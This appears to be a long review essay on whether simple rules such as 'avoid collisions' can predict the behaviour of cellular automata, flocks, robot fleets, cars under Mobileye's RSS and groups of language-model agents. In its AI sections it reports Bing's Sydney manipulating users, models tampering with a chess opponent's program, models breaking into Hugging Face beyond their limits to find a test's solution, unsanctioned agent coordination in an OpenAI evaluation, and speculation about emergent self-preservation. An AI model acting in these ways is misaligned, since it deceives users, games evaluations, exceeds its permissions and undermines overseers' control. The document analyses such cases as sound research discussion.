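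Running Rule 110 for t steps to find the value of one cell takes t² updates, or a million for 1,000 steps. A computer with enough processors could update a whole row at once, but it would still need 1,000 rounds, and a real shortcut would need far fewer. Later researchers proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes a little too far in treating the result as proof that Rule 110 allows no shortcuts.

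Prediction is also P-complete for other systems of moving objects. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves this for two models of a gas in which particles travel along a grid and collide.

Computational irreducibility is a less precise idea. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that it isn't always clear how to compare the running times of different kinds of computer, and that Wolfram's claim that irreducible systems are common came from numerical experiments. Irreducibility is little obstacle to a designer who can simulate a day of robot traffic in a minute, because the simulation gives the answer well in advance, even without a formula.

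### How blocks in a box can encode a computation

Some questions about avoiding contact are hard even when the agents' rules are fully known. In 1984, Hopcroft, Schwartz and Sharir studied whether rectangles packed into a box can get from one arrangement to another by sliding and turning without ever overlapping. According to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Spirakis and Yap had already shown the problem to be hard in a weaker sense. Hopcroft and colleagues showed that it is PSPACE-hard and renamed it the Warehouseman's Problem.

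PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, with no limit on time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in this class. All known methods for solving PSPACE-hard problems can take time that grows exponentially with the problem's size.

A box of sliding rectangles can be this difficult even though the only rule is that they may not overlap. Hearn and Demaine's proof in *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* makes the reason fairly easy to see. They pack blocks so that block C can slide down only after block A has moved left and block B has moved down, which makes C's position depend on "A and B". In a different packing, C can move after either of the others has moved, which gives "A or B".

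When a block moves, it leaves a gap that the next block can move into, so the gap carries a signal through the box as a wire would. Many small groups of blocks can therefore together form a circuit for a logical formula, with one block that can get out only if the formula is true. Deciding whether that block can get out is then as hard as deciding whether the formula is true.

The formulas in the proof contain conditions such as "for every x there is a y for which exactly one of x and y is true". Checking this condition requires finding a suitable y when x is false and another when x is true. Some blocks act as a memory, recording that a suitable y was found for the first value of x, and the final block stays locked until one has been found for the second value too. With 30 variables like x, the blocks have to go through more than a billion combinations of values.

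The proof by Hopcroft and colleagues needed some rectangles that grew with the box. Hearn and Demaine proved that the problem remains PSPACE-hard when every block is a 1×2 domino and the goal is to move just one of them. A fast method exists when every block is a single grid square.

The blocks have no policy, and the question is whether any series of moves would work. For robots with fixed policies, a designer can run a simulation to see what they will do. It is harder to determine whether any series of moves could free robots that are stuck. The answer was obvious for the two robots in the corridor, which could never pass each other, but it might not be in a tightly packed warehouse.

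### How long a flock takes to settle

A system with a predictable final state can also take an extremely long time to reach it. Chazelle (2009), in *The Convergence of Bird Flocking*, studied a model in which each bird repeatedly averages its velocity with those of all birds within one unit of distance. He treated any two birds within that distance as linked, and asked how long it could take for the links to stop changing.

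Chazelle proved that for some starting arrangements of n birds, the links keep changing for more steps than a tower of exponentials of height log₂(n/2). A tower of height 1 is 2, and each further level raises 2 to the power of the previous result, so the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next number has 19,729 digits. The height grows by one each time the number of birds doubles. The proof assumes large flocks, but applied to small ones, the formula gives more than 65,536 steps for 32 birds and more than the 19,729-digit number for 64. Chazelle also proved that a tower of height 4 log₂ n is always enough steps for the links to stop changing.

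The delay comes from groups of birds that fly at very small angles to each other. If two groups are 100 units apart and get closer by a millionth of a unit per step, they take about 100 million steps to meet. Averaging shrinks the remaining differences in velocity. In a simplified case where these differences halve at every step, a difference after T steps is about 2⁻ᵀ of its original size, and a gap closing at that rate takes about 2ᵀ steps to close. If each wait is exponential in the one before, the total time grows as a tower of exponentials.

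An observer would notice very little of this. Each bird's direction is essentially fixed after at most about n raised to a multiple of n³ steps, which is also a huge number but far smaller than the tower. After that, groups can still merge but no longer break up. Chazelle says his bounds obviously have no bearing on real birds. His model also has no rule against collisions, so the result covers only the alignment part of flocking.

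### Worst cases and typical cases

These proofs concern the worst case, which real robots arguably rarely meet. Hearn and Demaine carefully arranged their dominoes to form a logical circuit, and a half-empty warehouse doesn't form one by accident. The problem also becomes easier when few objects are involved. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Motion Planning for Rectangular Robots* (2024) describes a method for two discs among n walls that runs in time proportional to at most n³. It also cites a version of the car-sliding puzzle Rush Hour that remains manageable as the board grows if either the number of cars or the number of moves is small.

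Chazelle denies that his slow flocks are pathological, meaning that their starting positions don't have to be extremely precise. About log₂ n binary digits per bird are enough. But his proof also allows a few tiny adjustments to the velocities along the way, and an arrangement that is easy to write down can still be very unlikely to occur by chance. He does not claim that a randomly chosen flock would take as long.

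The engineer is therefore right that the proofs give little reason to expect trouble in an ordinary fleet. But they do give a reason to doubt any product that claims to check every possible layout quickly, because it would have to solve PSPACE-hard problems fast, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

### What averages can reveal

A group's behaviour can be easy to predict even when each individual's behaviour is unpredictable. If 1,000 people each toss a coin to choose a side of a corridor, nobody can predict which side any one of them will choose. But about 95 per cent of the time, between 469 and 531 of them will choose the left.

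A forecast of how many people in a crowd of 1,000 will go left depends on them choosing independently. If each person copies whoever is in front, the first few may decide for everyone, and the number who go left could be close to 0 or 1,000. Collision avoidance also makes people's choices depend on each other, because they react to one another's positions. Averages are still useful then, but only for quantities that don't depend on which way the group goes. For example, a forecaster may not know which side of a corridor will become the northbound lane, but can still estimate the number of lanes from the corridor's width.

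The flocking agents trained by Brambati and colleagues reached about 0.95 on an order parameter, a number that measures how ordered a system is, although nothing in their training favoured one direction of flight. The thresholds at which behaviour changes are often predictable too, such as the spread of directions at which lanes dissolve or the density at which Rule 184 traffic starts to jam. Kok, Lim and Chan (2015), in *Crowd Behavior Analysis*, describe models that treat a dense crowd as a fluid instead of following each person.

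Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this approach on cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, assigned each block a simplified value, and looked for a new rule that predicted these values exactly. They found one for 240 of the 256 simplest rules, and suspected that more computing power would have let them find one for the other 16.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a shortcut for predicting some of the behaviour of Rule 146, a cellular automaton that produces seemingly random patterns. They divided its cells into groups of three and counted a group as black only if all three cells were black. The groups then follow a rule under which black regions steadily shrink. The shortcut shows how large black regions disappear, but gives no information about the smaller patterns.

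They also found simplified versions of Rule 110, but one was trivial because it tracks only a pattern that Rule 110 can never produce, and correctly predicts that the pattern will be absent after the first step. The features of a system that are easy to predict may therefore not be the ones people care about. For example, the average flow on a road is of limited use to a passenger who wants to know whether her car will get stuck.

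### Whether "complex" explains anything

*Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* suggests defining the complexity of a physical system as the time, memory or other resources needed to predict it. With this definition, it is circular to say that a system is hard to predict because it is complex. Parwani's definition, which requires behaviour that is not an obvious consequence of the interactions, has a similar problem.

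The definition is harmless if somebody separately establishes that prediction is difficult. The paper does this for two rules in which each cell adopts the majority value among its neighbours. It shows how to build logical circuits into the starting arrangement, so that predicting the cells is as hard as working out what the circuit does. This is a proof about the rules, whereas a person might fail to predict the cells only through lack of effort. Wolfram's examples are weaker in this respect, because he infers from pictures of their behaviour that a shortcut to predicting it is implausible.

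An explanation of why a system is hard to predict needs a cause that can be described without mentioning prediction. In *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026), that cause is an extra dimension. The paper examines a majority rule under which cells can change in only one direction. The rule is easy to predict in a single row, but predicting a two-dimensional automaton built from the same rule is P-complete.

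The number of parts and the simplicity of their rules are not enough to determine whether a system's behaviour can be predicted. Rule 184 and Rule 110 both have eight entries, use the same neighbours and run on any number of cells, yet there is an exact formula for the traffic in Rule 184, while Rule 110 can carry out any computation. Someone who knows only that a fleet has many robots with short rules cannot tell which of the two it will resemble.

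## Whether the argument carries over to AI systems

Some writers extend the thesis about avoidance rules from flocks, crowds and fleets to advanced AI. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. A base rule such as "avoid collisions" leaves its target open.
2. Interaction and learning fill the gap.
3. Nobody can read the resulting behaviour off the rule.
4. Advanced AI systems are complex adaptive systems.
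5. Therefore, simple base rules do not by themselves secure the behaviour that the designer of an advanced AI system intends.

The conclusion is easy to accept because it includes the words "by themselves". A parked robot obeys a rule against collisions, so the rule alone can't guarantee that the robot delivers anything, even if the robot is alone in an empty room and never learns. Premise 1 is enough to show this. The other premises matter for the stronger, disputed conclusion that this gap is hard to close, because a designer who adds another rule can't predict what the system will do with that one either.

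### How a language model fills the gap

Large language models have learned from human text, which contains much about what people want but seldom state. If someone asks such a model to get a robot across a room without touching anything, it will probably suggest a route rather than advise keeping the robot still. The model can also ask what the user means, which a Didabot could not do.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) gives an idea of how much prior knowledge models apply to a bare description. Barrie and Törnberg described a game to 14 models, ten times each, without naming it. In the game, two players each pick an option, and both gain points if their choices match and lose points if they don't. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the strategy.

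An instruction may still permit many behaviours, but a language model doesn't treat them all as equally good. This fits premise 2, since learning settles what the instruction leaves open, and here it often settles on what people meant. That is a serious objection to predicting disaster from vague wording alone. The objection is weaker when a model understands a request and does something else. The models that tampered with their opponent's chess program had presumably read plenty about fair play. Understanding what people value also doesn't help if training rewards a model for an incomplete objective, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

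In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run, and told them at the start of every cycle that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The agents could keep notes between cycles and message a human operator, but they could not act on anything outside the experiment.

The agents' behaviour fell into three patterns. In seven runs they set themselves a project, in four they ran experiments on themselves, and in seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time, and Grok 4 did each of the three once. One o3 agent chose a project on ant colonies. It invented a route-finding method in which simulated ants also mark bad paths, then wrote a program for the method but had no way to run it.

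These were single agents, so they give no evidence about interaction. They do support the part of premise 2 about learning, because the instructions did not favour ant colonies over philosophy, and Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training. For three of the six models, a reader of the first two runs could have predicted the kind of thing the agent did in the third. Details were harder to predict. For example, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead.

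The models also differed in how often they consulted the operator, from 0.7 messages a run for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. So a model that can ask people what they want may rarely do it, although an agent without a task has less to ask about.

### Whether a neural network is a complex adaptive system

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued for premise 4 in 2023. His definition of a complex adaptive system is close to Holland's. He counts a neural network's layers and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as the components that adapt. He argues that straightforward attempts to control such systems tend to backfire. For example, a city builds a road to relieve congestion, but the road attracts new drivers. A park brings in a predator to control an invasive species, but the predator also eats native animals.

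Steinhardt is especially concerned about goals that emerge in the whole system. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest although each ant follows simple rules, and well-meaning people can form an organisation that does harm. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people took more care as cases rose and less as they fell, so society behaved as if it were trying to keep the average number of people each patient infected close to one. Steinhardt thinks self-preservation and growth are common emergent goals across very different systems.

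The pandemic example shows how loosely the word "goal" applies here. Feedback held the infection number near one, much as a thermostat holds a temperature, without anyone aiming for it. A tendency to grow would be more worrying, because it has no stopping point. But living things and firms preserve themselves and grow in large part because evolution and competition have eliminated most of those that didn't. Training instead selects a network for low loss, so this explanation carries over only if staying in operation or gaining resources helps the network lower its loss.

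Steinhardt also notes that ants, drivers and traders are agents, while neurons are not. He answers that agency might appear at a level between the neuron and the whole network. His example is obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a compulsion such as constant cleaning involves only part of the brain, yet patients produce justifications for it and may resist treatment. He adds that a network belongs to a larger system of users, other models and the internet, and that many parts of this system are agents. For example, if writing assistants made one style of prose easier to produce, that style could become dominant and then enter the training data of later models.

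The point about the larger system is the stronger of these answers. The comparison with compulsions shows that such a thing can happen in a human brain, but does little to show that it happens in a trained network. A network fits Holland's definition during training, because each weight changes in response to the effects of the others. After release its weights usually stay fixed, which makes it more like a boid than a trader, although text from earlier in a task, including its own notes, can still change its responses. A group of agents with memories, or a network together with its users, fits the definition much better.

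Steinhardt had little direct evidence of emergent goals in networks. His main example was Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to convince a user that the year was 2022 and to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. He conceded that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in deep networks, but he expected them to arise.

Szeider's experiment is a small test of that expectation. No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. This is evidence against a strong general drive towards self-preservation or growth in those models, but the runs were short, the agents had few means of expanding, and nothing obstructed them. The models that broke into Hugging Face a year later went beyond the limits set for them, apparently to find the solution to a test rather than to survive or grow.

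### Circular definitions and single attempts

One critic objected that Steinhardt's thesis is partly circular, because people call a system complex to the extent that they find it hard to understand, and so hard to control. The objection doesn't quite apply to Steinhardt's definition, which mentions adapting parts rather than difficulty, but it does apply to any argument that goes from "complex" to "uncontrollable" without giving a mechanism. The critic complained that Steinhardt often blames "interactions and feedback loops" without further detail.

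The critic had a better point about the examples. In most of them, control is judged by a single attempt, but the people in charge also get feedback and can use it to do better next time. At Waymo's car park, for example, the honking stopped within a week of the first, unsuccessful fix.

A similar dispute concerned modularity, the division of a system into separate parts. Steinhardt cites the separation of powers in the United States, which the branches of government have learned to get round. The critic replied that Steinhardt never asks how much worse things might have been without it. The critic also noted that GPT-4 had written Steinhardt's examples, and took this as a sign that such models are relatively easy to control. This is rather weak evidence, since nobody doubts that models usually follow instructions.

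Repeated attempts help only if people can see each failure and can still try again. People notice when cars honk because the noise wakes the neighbours, but they get no such warning when a model has learned to give persuasive wrong answers. Another respondent, more pessimistic than Steinhardt, doubted that people could properly supervise a model far more capable than themselves.

### Bounded alignment

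In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) applies the same premise to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an autonomous agent that can exploit its environment in almost any situation, including very unfamiliar ones. Such an agent would be a complex adaptive system in a complex environment. Minai argues that nobody could anticipate every situation it would meet or predict whether it would behave acceptably. Its values would emerge partly from its experience and could keep changing.

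He doesn't think engineers can remove this problem, because the qualities that make an agent useful also make it dangerous. He lists 13 such qualities, including autonomy, creativity and motivation of its own, and contrasts them with safety attributes such as obedience and honesty. A creative agent that makes its own plans can also deceive. He concludes that complete alignment is impossible even in principle, and that developers should aim for what he calls bounded alignment. This means that almost everyone the agent affects finds its behaviour almost always acceptable, though not necessarily the best possible. People expect no more than this from one another or from trained animals.

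Minai overstates the conflict between usefulness and safety. He says that even a robot waiter would need all 13 qualities, but one of them is an exceptional ability to do things that humans can't, and human waiters do the job without it. Robotaxis carry passengers through cities without setting their own goals.

It can also be possible to guarantee something about a system whose behaviour is unpredictable. Lamport didn't know the order in which the producer and the consumer would run, but he proved that his message store would never overflow. Nobody has a comparable proof for the behaviour of a general-purpose language model, so Minai may well be right in practice. But the problem then is the lack of a proof, and unpredictability alone doesn't show that a proof is impossible.

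Minai makes three recommendations:

- Developers should design agents so that agents and people can form adequate ideas of each other's minds.
- Agents should have built-in features that limit or expose bad behaviour before it becomes dangerous.
- Ethical training should begin at the start and grow with the agent's abilities, as it does with children.

Developers now usually train a capable model first and correct its behaviour afterwards, which Minai compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He suggests giving agents more animal-like architectures and drives, so that people can understand and train them in familiar ways. This suggestion is awkward for anyone who shares Steinhardt's concern about self-preservation, because Minai counts self-preservation among the basic drives of any generally intelligent agent. An animal-like agent might be easier to understand but harder to switch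 off. Minai reports no experiments, so his recommendations remain untested.

### Groups that settle on a word

Groups of language-model agents allow a more direct test of the comparison with flocks and crowds. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 copies of one model play the kind of game that Barrie and Törnberg later described to their models. The program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but its instructions mentioned only one other player, not the group.

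With all four models, the whole group came to use a single letter, and with three of them this happened by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Agents earned points for matching a partner, so the result resembles the velocity matching of Reynolds's boids more than lane formation, and it is not very surprising that the whole group ended up agreeing. But the instructions did not determine which letter the group would settle on, just as a corridor does not determine which side becomes the northbound lane.

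The choice of letter is better evidence of something that appears only through interaction. In a version with two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M on their first turn 50.8 per cent of the time, which was not statistically different from chance. By the third turn they picked M 56.3 per cent of the time. The increase came from how the model reacted to failure. After two failed attempts to match, an agent that had tried M and then Q returned to M with a probability of 0.85, while one that had tried Q and then M returned to Q with a probability of only 0.45. M then appeared in more matches, which made agents more likely to repeat it. Testing agents with empty memories would not have revealed this bias.

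After a first mismatch, these agents nearly always switched to the letter their partner had used. If the same two met again on the next turn, they would therefore swap letters and fail to match again about 95 per cent of the time, like two pedestrians who keep stepping into each other's way. In a group of 24, each agent usually met a different agent next.

Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers introduced agents that always used the other. To overturn the convention, these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter.

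Barrie and Törnberg doubted that anything had emerged, because the models recognise the game and may simply reproduce outcomes described in their training data. The program also kept a list of each agent's options and cut it down to the matching word after a success, which they thought made further agreement trivial. Boids don't raise the same doubt, because they aren't trained on descriptions of flocking.

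Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argued that every model they questioned treated the game as having a single opponent. The strategy the models recommended, keeping the first choice that works, would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. They added that if the models were only repeating a known result, a committed minority would not change a group's choice, and the collective bias would not differ between models. The reply is convincing about the collective bias but less so about the agreement, because a model could have learned from text how people arrive at a shared word even if it does not recognise that it is in a group.

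In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, an overlapping team (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) then varied the size of the group. They measured how likely each of four models was to choose a given word in every possible state of memory, and ran simulations with these probabilities in place of the models. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen the agents' initial preference, create one where there had been none, or reverse it. Groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two, although individual agents of all four started with nearly the same preference.

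Larger groups were easier to predict. For one pair of words, the share of runs in which GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word rose from 63 per cent to 100 per cent as the group grew. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The researchers could calculate the outcome, which counts against a strong version of premise 3. But they calculated it from the agents' measured policy, and nobody could have worked it out from the instruction to match a partner.

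### Groups that follow the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied opinions in nine models, using 100 pairs of opposing views. In a typical experiment, 50 agents, all copies of one model, each held one of two opinions, A or B. At each step the program picked one agent, showed it all the other agents' opinions and asked for its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and no reward for agreeing.

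For almost all models and opinions, one formula described the probability that an agent would choose A:

P = ½(1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here m is the share of agents for A minus the share for B, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. With illustrative values of 2 for β and 0.1 for h, it gives these results:

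| Agents for A | m | Probability that the next agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0.23 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.06 |

An evenly divided group moves towards A. A group that starts with 90 per cent for B moves further towards B and stays there for a long time, at about 96 per cent, although every member leans towards A. When β is 2, a group can get stuck like this only if h, the strength of that leaning, is below about 0.27. If h is higher, the group moves back towards A.

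De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h for each model and pair of opinions and calculated which groups could get stuck. Groups could get stuck on about 60 per cent of the pairs for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT. When the researchers started groups on the side opposite to their leaning, the calculation correctly identified which stayed there and which returned. Gemma 3 groups always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, but on a question about gender self-identification they could remain on the side they would have rejected if they had started evenly split.

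The researchers also got a group to change to the opposite view by adding 35 agents with a fixed opinion to 50 ordinary ones, and the group kept its new view after they removed the 35. They warn that small numbers of hostile agents could do this, but 35 out of 85 is not a small number, even if other models and questions need fewer. "Misaligned" here means only that a group holds the view opposite to its own leaning, which on a disputed question need not be wrong or harmful.

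The experiment supports the claim that a group starting from an even split can behave in ways its members would not. The comparison with a flock is limited, because each agent saw everyone's opinion, whereas a bird responds to a few neighbours. The experiment also weakens the claim that nobody can foresee such behaviour, since two measured numbers were enough to predict it.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which six autonomous agents exchanged messages with one another and with people on the chat platform Discord. The agents took on different social roles: one was addressed most often by the others, another addressed the others most often, and a third stayed at the edge of the group. But the agents ran on four different kinds of model, and only the agent at the edge ran on a local one, so the roles may come more from differences between the models than from the interaction.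 Early on, the agents did almost nothing except react, and they continued to start so little activity themselves that the researchers changed the system. Brooks's robot Allen behaved similarly when only its lowest layer was running, moving only when somebody approached.

METR reported in August 2026 that many agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated in a way that nobody had sanctioned.

### Quiet successes

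Much of the evidence for the argument is skewed because failures attract more attention than successes. Waymo's stalled cars made the news after San Francisco's power cut, but the 7,000 dark junctions its cars crossed that day appeared mainly in the company's own account. Such cases, like the entries on Krakovna's list of specification gaming, don't show how often simple rules go wrong. The experiments on conventions and opinions are better in this respect because the researchers tested a fixed list of words or opinions and also reported the groups in which nothing went wrong.

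Many systems with simple rules work well. Keeping to one side of the road prevents many collisions, and a thermostat can run for decades without doing anything unexpected. These cases count against the stronger conclusion, that such gaps are generally hard to close. They don't refute the weaker conclusion in step 5, because the rules don't work by themselves. Drivers keep to one side on marked roads, after passing a test, and with police enforcing the rule. A thermostat controls one quantity in one building, and its designer can foresee nearly everything that will happen to it.

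Altmann and colleagues consider a designer who wants some overall behaviour from a group but has to write a separate specification for each agent. Together, these specifications may leave out part of what the designer wanted. They call the result emergent when every agent meets its own specification but the group doesn't behave as the designer intended. Checking the agents one at a time can't detect this. When the two agents blocked each other in a doorway, each had correctly taken its shortest path.

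In that case the fix was easy. For agents that planned their routes, the researchers penalised some steps more than others, so that the two no longer arrived at the door together, and both reached their targets in about 17 steps on average. For agents that learned, they first sent one on a short detour. Both fixes relied on knowing which agents would meet and where, and developers who release a general-purpose agent onto the internet usually know neither.

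## Ways to design adaptive systems around simple rules

Designers who can't foresee every encounter can still make unexpected behaviour less likely. They can spell out the avoidance rule, run it alongside a separate goal, test agents in groups, have an agent ask what people want, or limit what they build. Each method addresses a different part of the problem and has drawbacks.

### Writing the rule out in full

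Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a detailed attempt to define "avoid collisions" for cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) first drops the literal rule, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. Only leaving the car parked would rule that out. RSS therefore requires that a car never cause a collision, and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

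For a car that follows another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might still accelerate, at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

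Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The first three terms are 10, 0.25 and 55.1 metres, and subtracting the fourth, 25 metres, gives a safe distance of 40.4 metres. Human drivers who follow the two-second rule, which Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* describes as an intuitive way to keep a safe distance, would leave 40 metres. But the result depends heavily on the values chosen.

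| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| The front car might stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The last row treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to set the values. The full rule is therefore underspecified until someone chooses these values, but people can at least see and argue about them.

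When the distance falls below d, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within its response time and continue until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions resembles Lamport's proof about the message store. Two cars can collide only after the distance between them has become unsafe, and d is long enough for the rear car to respond and stop in time. Once the distance is safe again, the same argument applies. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B or reverses.

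When several cars are nearby, a car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest, which satisfies all the others. Reynolds's boids, by contrast, could hit a wall when two accelerations cancelled out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to choose their definitions carefully to keep the limits compatible. If the front car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

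RSS also settles most questions about who yields:

- The car behind is responsible for the distance to the car in front.
- If two cars drive towards each other in one lane, both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder.
- Where two routes cross, a car on the priority route can drive normally as long as the other car is able to stop before the crossing.
- A green light gives a car priority, but the car must still brake for another that is stuck in the junction, if there is enough distance to do so.
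- If another driver breaks the rules, a car must avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another.

Outside emergencies, these rules limit how a car may move but never require it to set off. RSS is a safety property, so a parked car satisfies it, and four cars that arrive together at a four-way stop could all obey it without any of them moving. This is an inference from the definitions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a driving policy must be useful as well as safe, but they leave usefulness to the rest of the car's software.

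The evidence for RSS consists largely of proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal proof of the same-lane rule, done with a program that checks proofs about moving systems. It also describes converting the model into Python code to look for counterexamples in simulation. Such a proof covers a car's decisions but doesn't show that the car will detect the vehicle in front. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that if a car departs from the prescribed response and a collision follows, the car is responsible under RSS even if the departure helped other road users.

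RSS has influenced several standards without becoming the general rule for driverless cars. According to Mobileye, a Chinese industry standard from 2019 uses it to define safe distances and proper responses. A working group at IEEE, an engineering association, reviewed RSS and other models while drafting the standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2021). That standard, published in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions that any such model must consider, such as how hard other road users may brake and how quickly they respond.

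According to IEEE's working group page, *WG*, the standard excludes perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A May 2026 amendment covers more scenarios and kinds of road user. IEEE (2026) lists eight companies with a vote in the group, including Waymo and Nvidia but not Mobileye. Researchers are still extending RSS itself. For example, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to cars that hand over part of the driving task to remote computers.

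Regulators can also define acceptable driving by comparison with a human. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, uses two models of a driver to separate motorway crashes that an automated car should prevent from those it can't. The test becomes whether a competent driver would have avoided the collision. Its reliability depends on the models, and one later comparison found that they did not respond to danger as competent, careful drivers do.

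### Keeping the rule as a filter over a goal

A designer can give the goal to one part of a system and the avoidance rule to another. A planner then proposes each movement, and a filter changes the proposal only if it would break the rule. Many such filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit of safety. The filter lets h shrink, but only in proportion to its size:

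rate at which h shrinks ≤ kh

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses.

Suppose a robot faces a wall at distance x and must stay at least half a metre away. Then h is x − 0.5, and if k is 1 per second, the robot's speed v towards the wall must satisfy v ≤ x − 0.5. It may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres from the wall and up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and it must stop at half a metre. If it always drives as fast as the filter allows, the margin shrinks from 2 metres to 0.74 after one second, 0.27 after two and 0.10 after three, but never reaches zero.

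The filter works only if the robot can brake as hard as the filter requires. At 2 metres per second, this robot has to slow down at 2 metres per second squared. A robot with weaker brakes needs a smaller k, so it has to start slowing down further from the wall.

The main advantage is that the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner, which may be a neural network that nobody can interpret, or even a person. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposes using RSS as a filter for human drivers. Automatic emergency brakes at the time came on when the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, fell to one or two seconds. A car going 10 metres per second could follow another going 9.99 metres per second from 3 centimetres away without triggering them. The RSS filter would have intervened much earlier, because it accounts for the possibility that the front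 car will brake.

Abrupt braking can itself cause an accident, since the driver behind may not expect it. The proposed system therefore brakes gently at first and then gradually harder, which also makes false alarms less dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that it would eliminate about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes. They based this estimate on the assumption that the system would fail in fewer than one in 100 dangerous situations, not on a test. For cars with existing warning and braking systems, the measured reduction in front-to-rear crashes causing injuries is 64 per cent.

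A filter prevents collisions but does not guarantee that the robot eventually reaches its destination, a property called liveness. If the destination is directly behind the wall, the planner keeps commanding forward motion, the filter keeps reducing the speed to zero, and the robot stays there forever. If the destination is behind the wall but further to the left, the robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the destination and gets stuck there. With the same filter, a round pillar is less likely to trap the robot, because a robot that approaches slightly off-centre slides past it.

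The roboticists Jaskaran Grover, Changliu Liu and Katia Sycara analysed such deadlocks among several robots in 2019. They compared a deadlocked robot to an object on which the forces balance, because the pull towards its goal cancels the push from the limits that other robots impose. In their method, the robots detect the deadlock, circle each other at a safe distance until they have changed places, and then continue. The researchers proved that this works and tried it on small wheeled robots. But they found that the analysis becomes roughly exponentially harder as robots are added, and their robots needed room to circle, which the two robots in the corridor don't have.

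A planner with a map can avoid many of these traps by looking for a route round the wall before the robot sets off. When agents could block each other, a designer can try to prevent the deadlock, as Altmann and colleagues did with the detour that kept two learning agents from meeting in a doorway. The detour added two steps to one agent's path, and both agents reached their targets after 13 steps on average, but training succeeded in only six of ten attempts.

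### Testing groups as well as single agents

Altmann and colleagues trained their agents separately and then tested them together, as might happen in a factory that buys robots from different suppliers. In 15 of 20 random arrangements of coins, one agent ended up uselessly following the other, a problem that would not have appeared if either agent had been tested alone. Changing how the agents chose their targets saved at least four steps on average.

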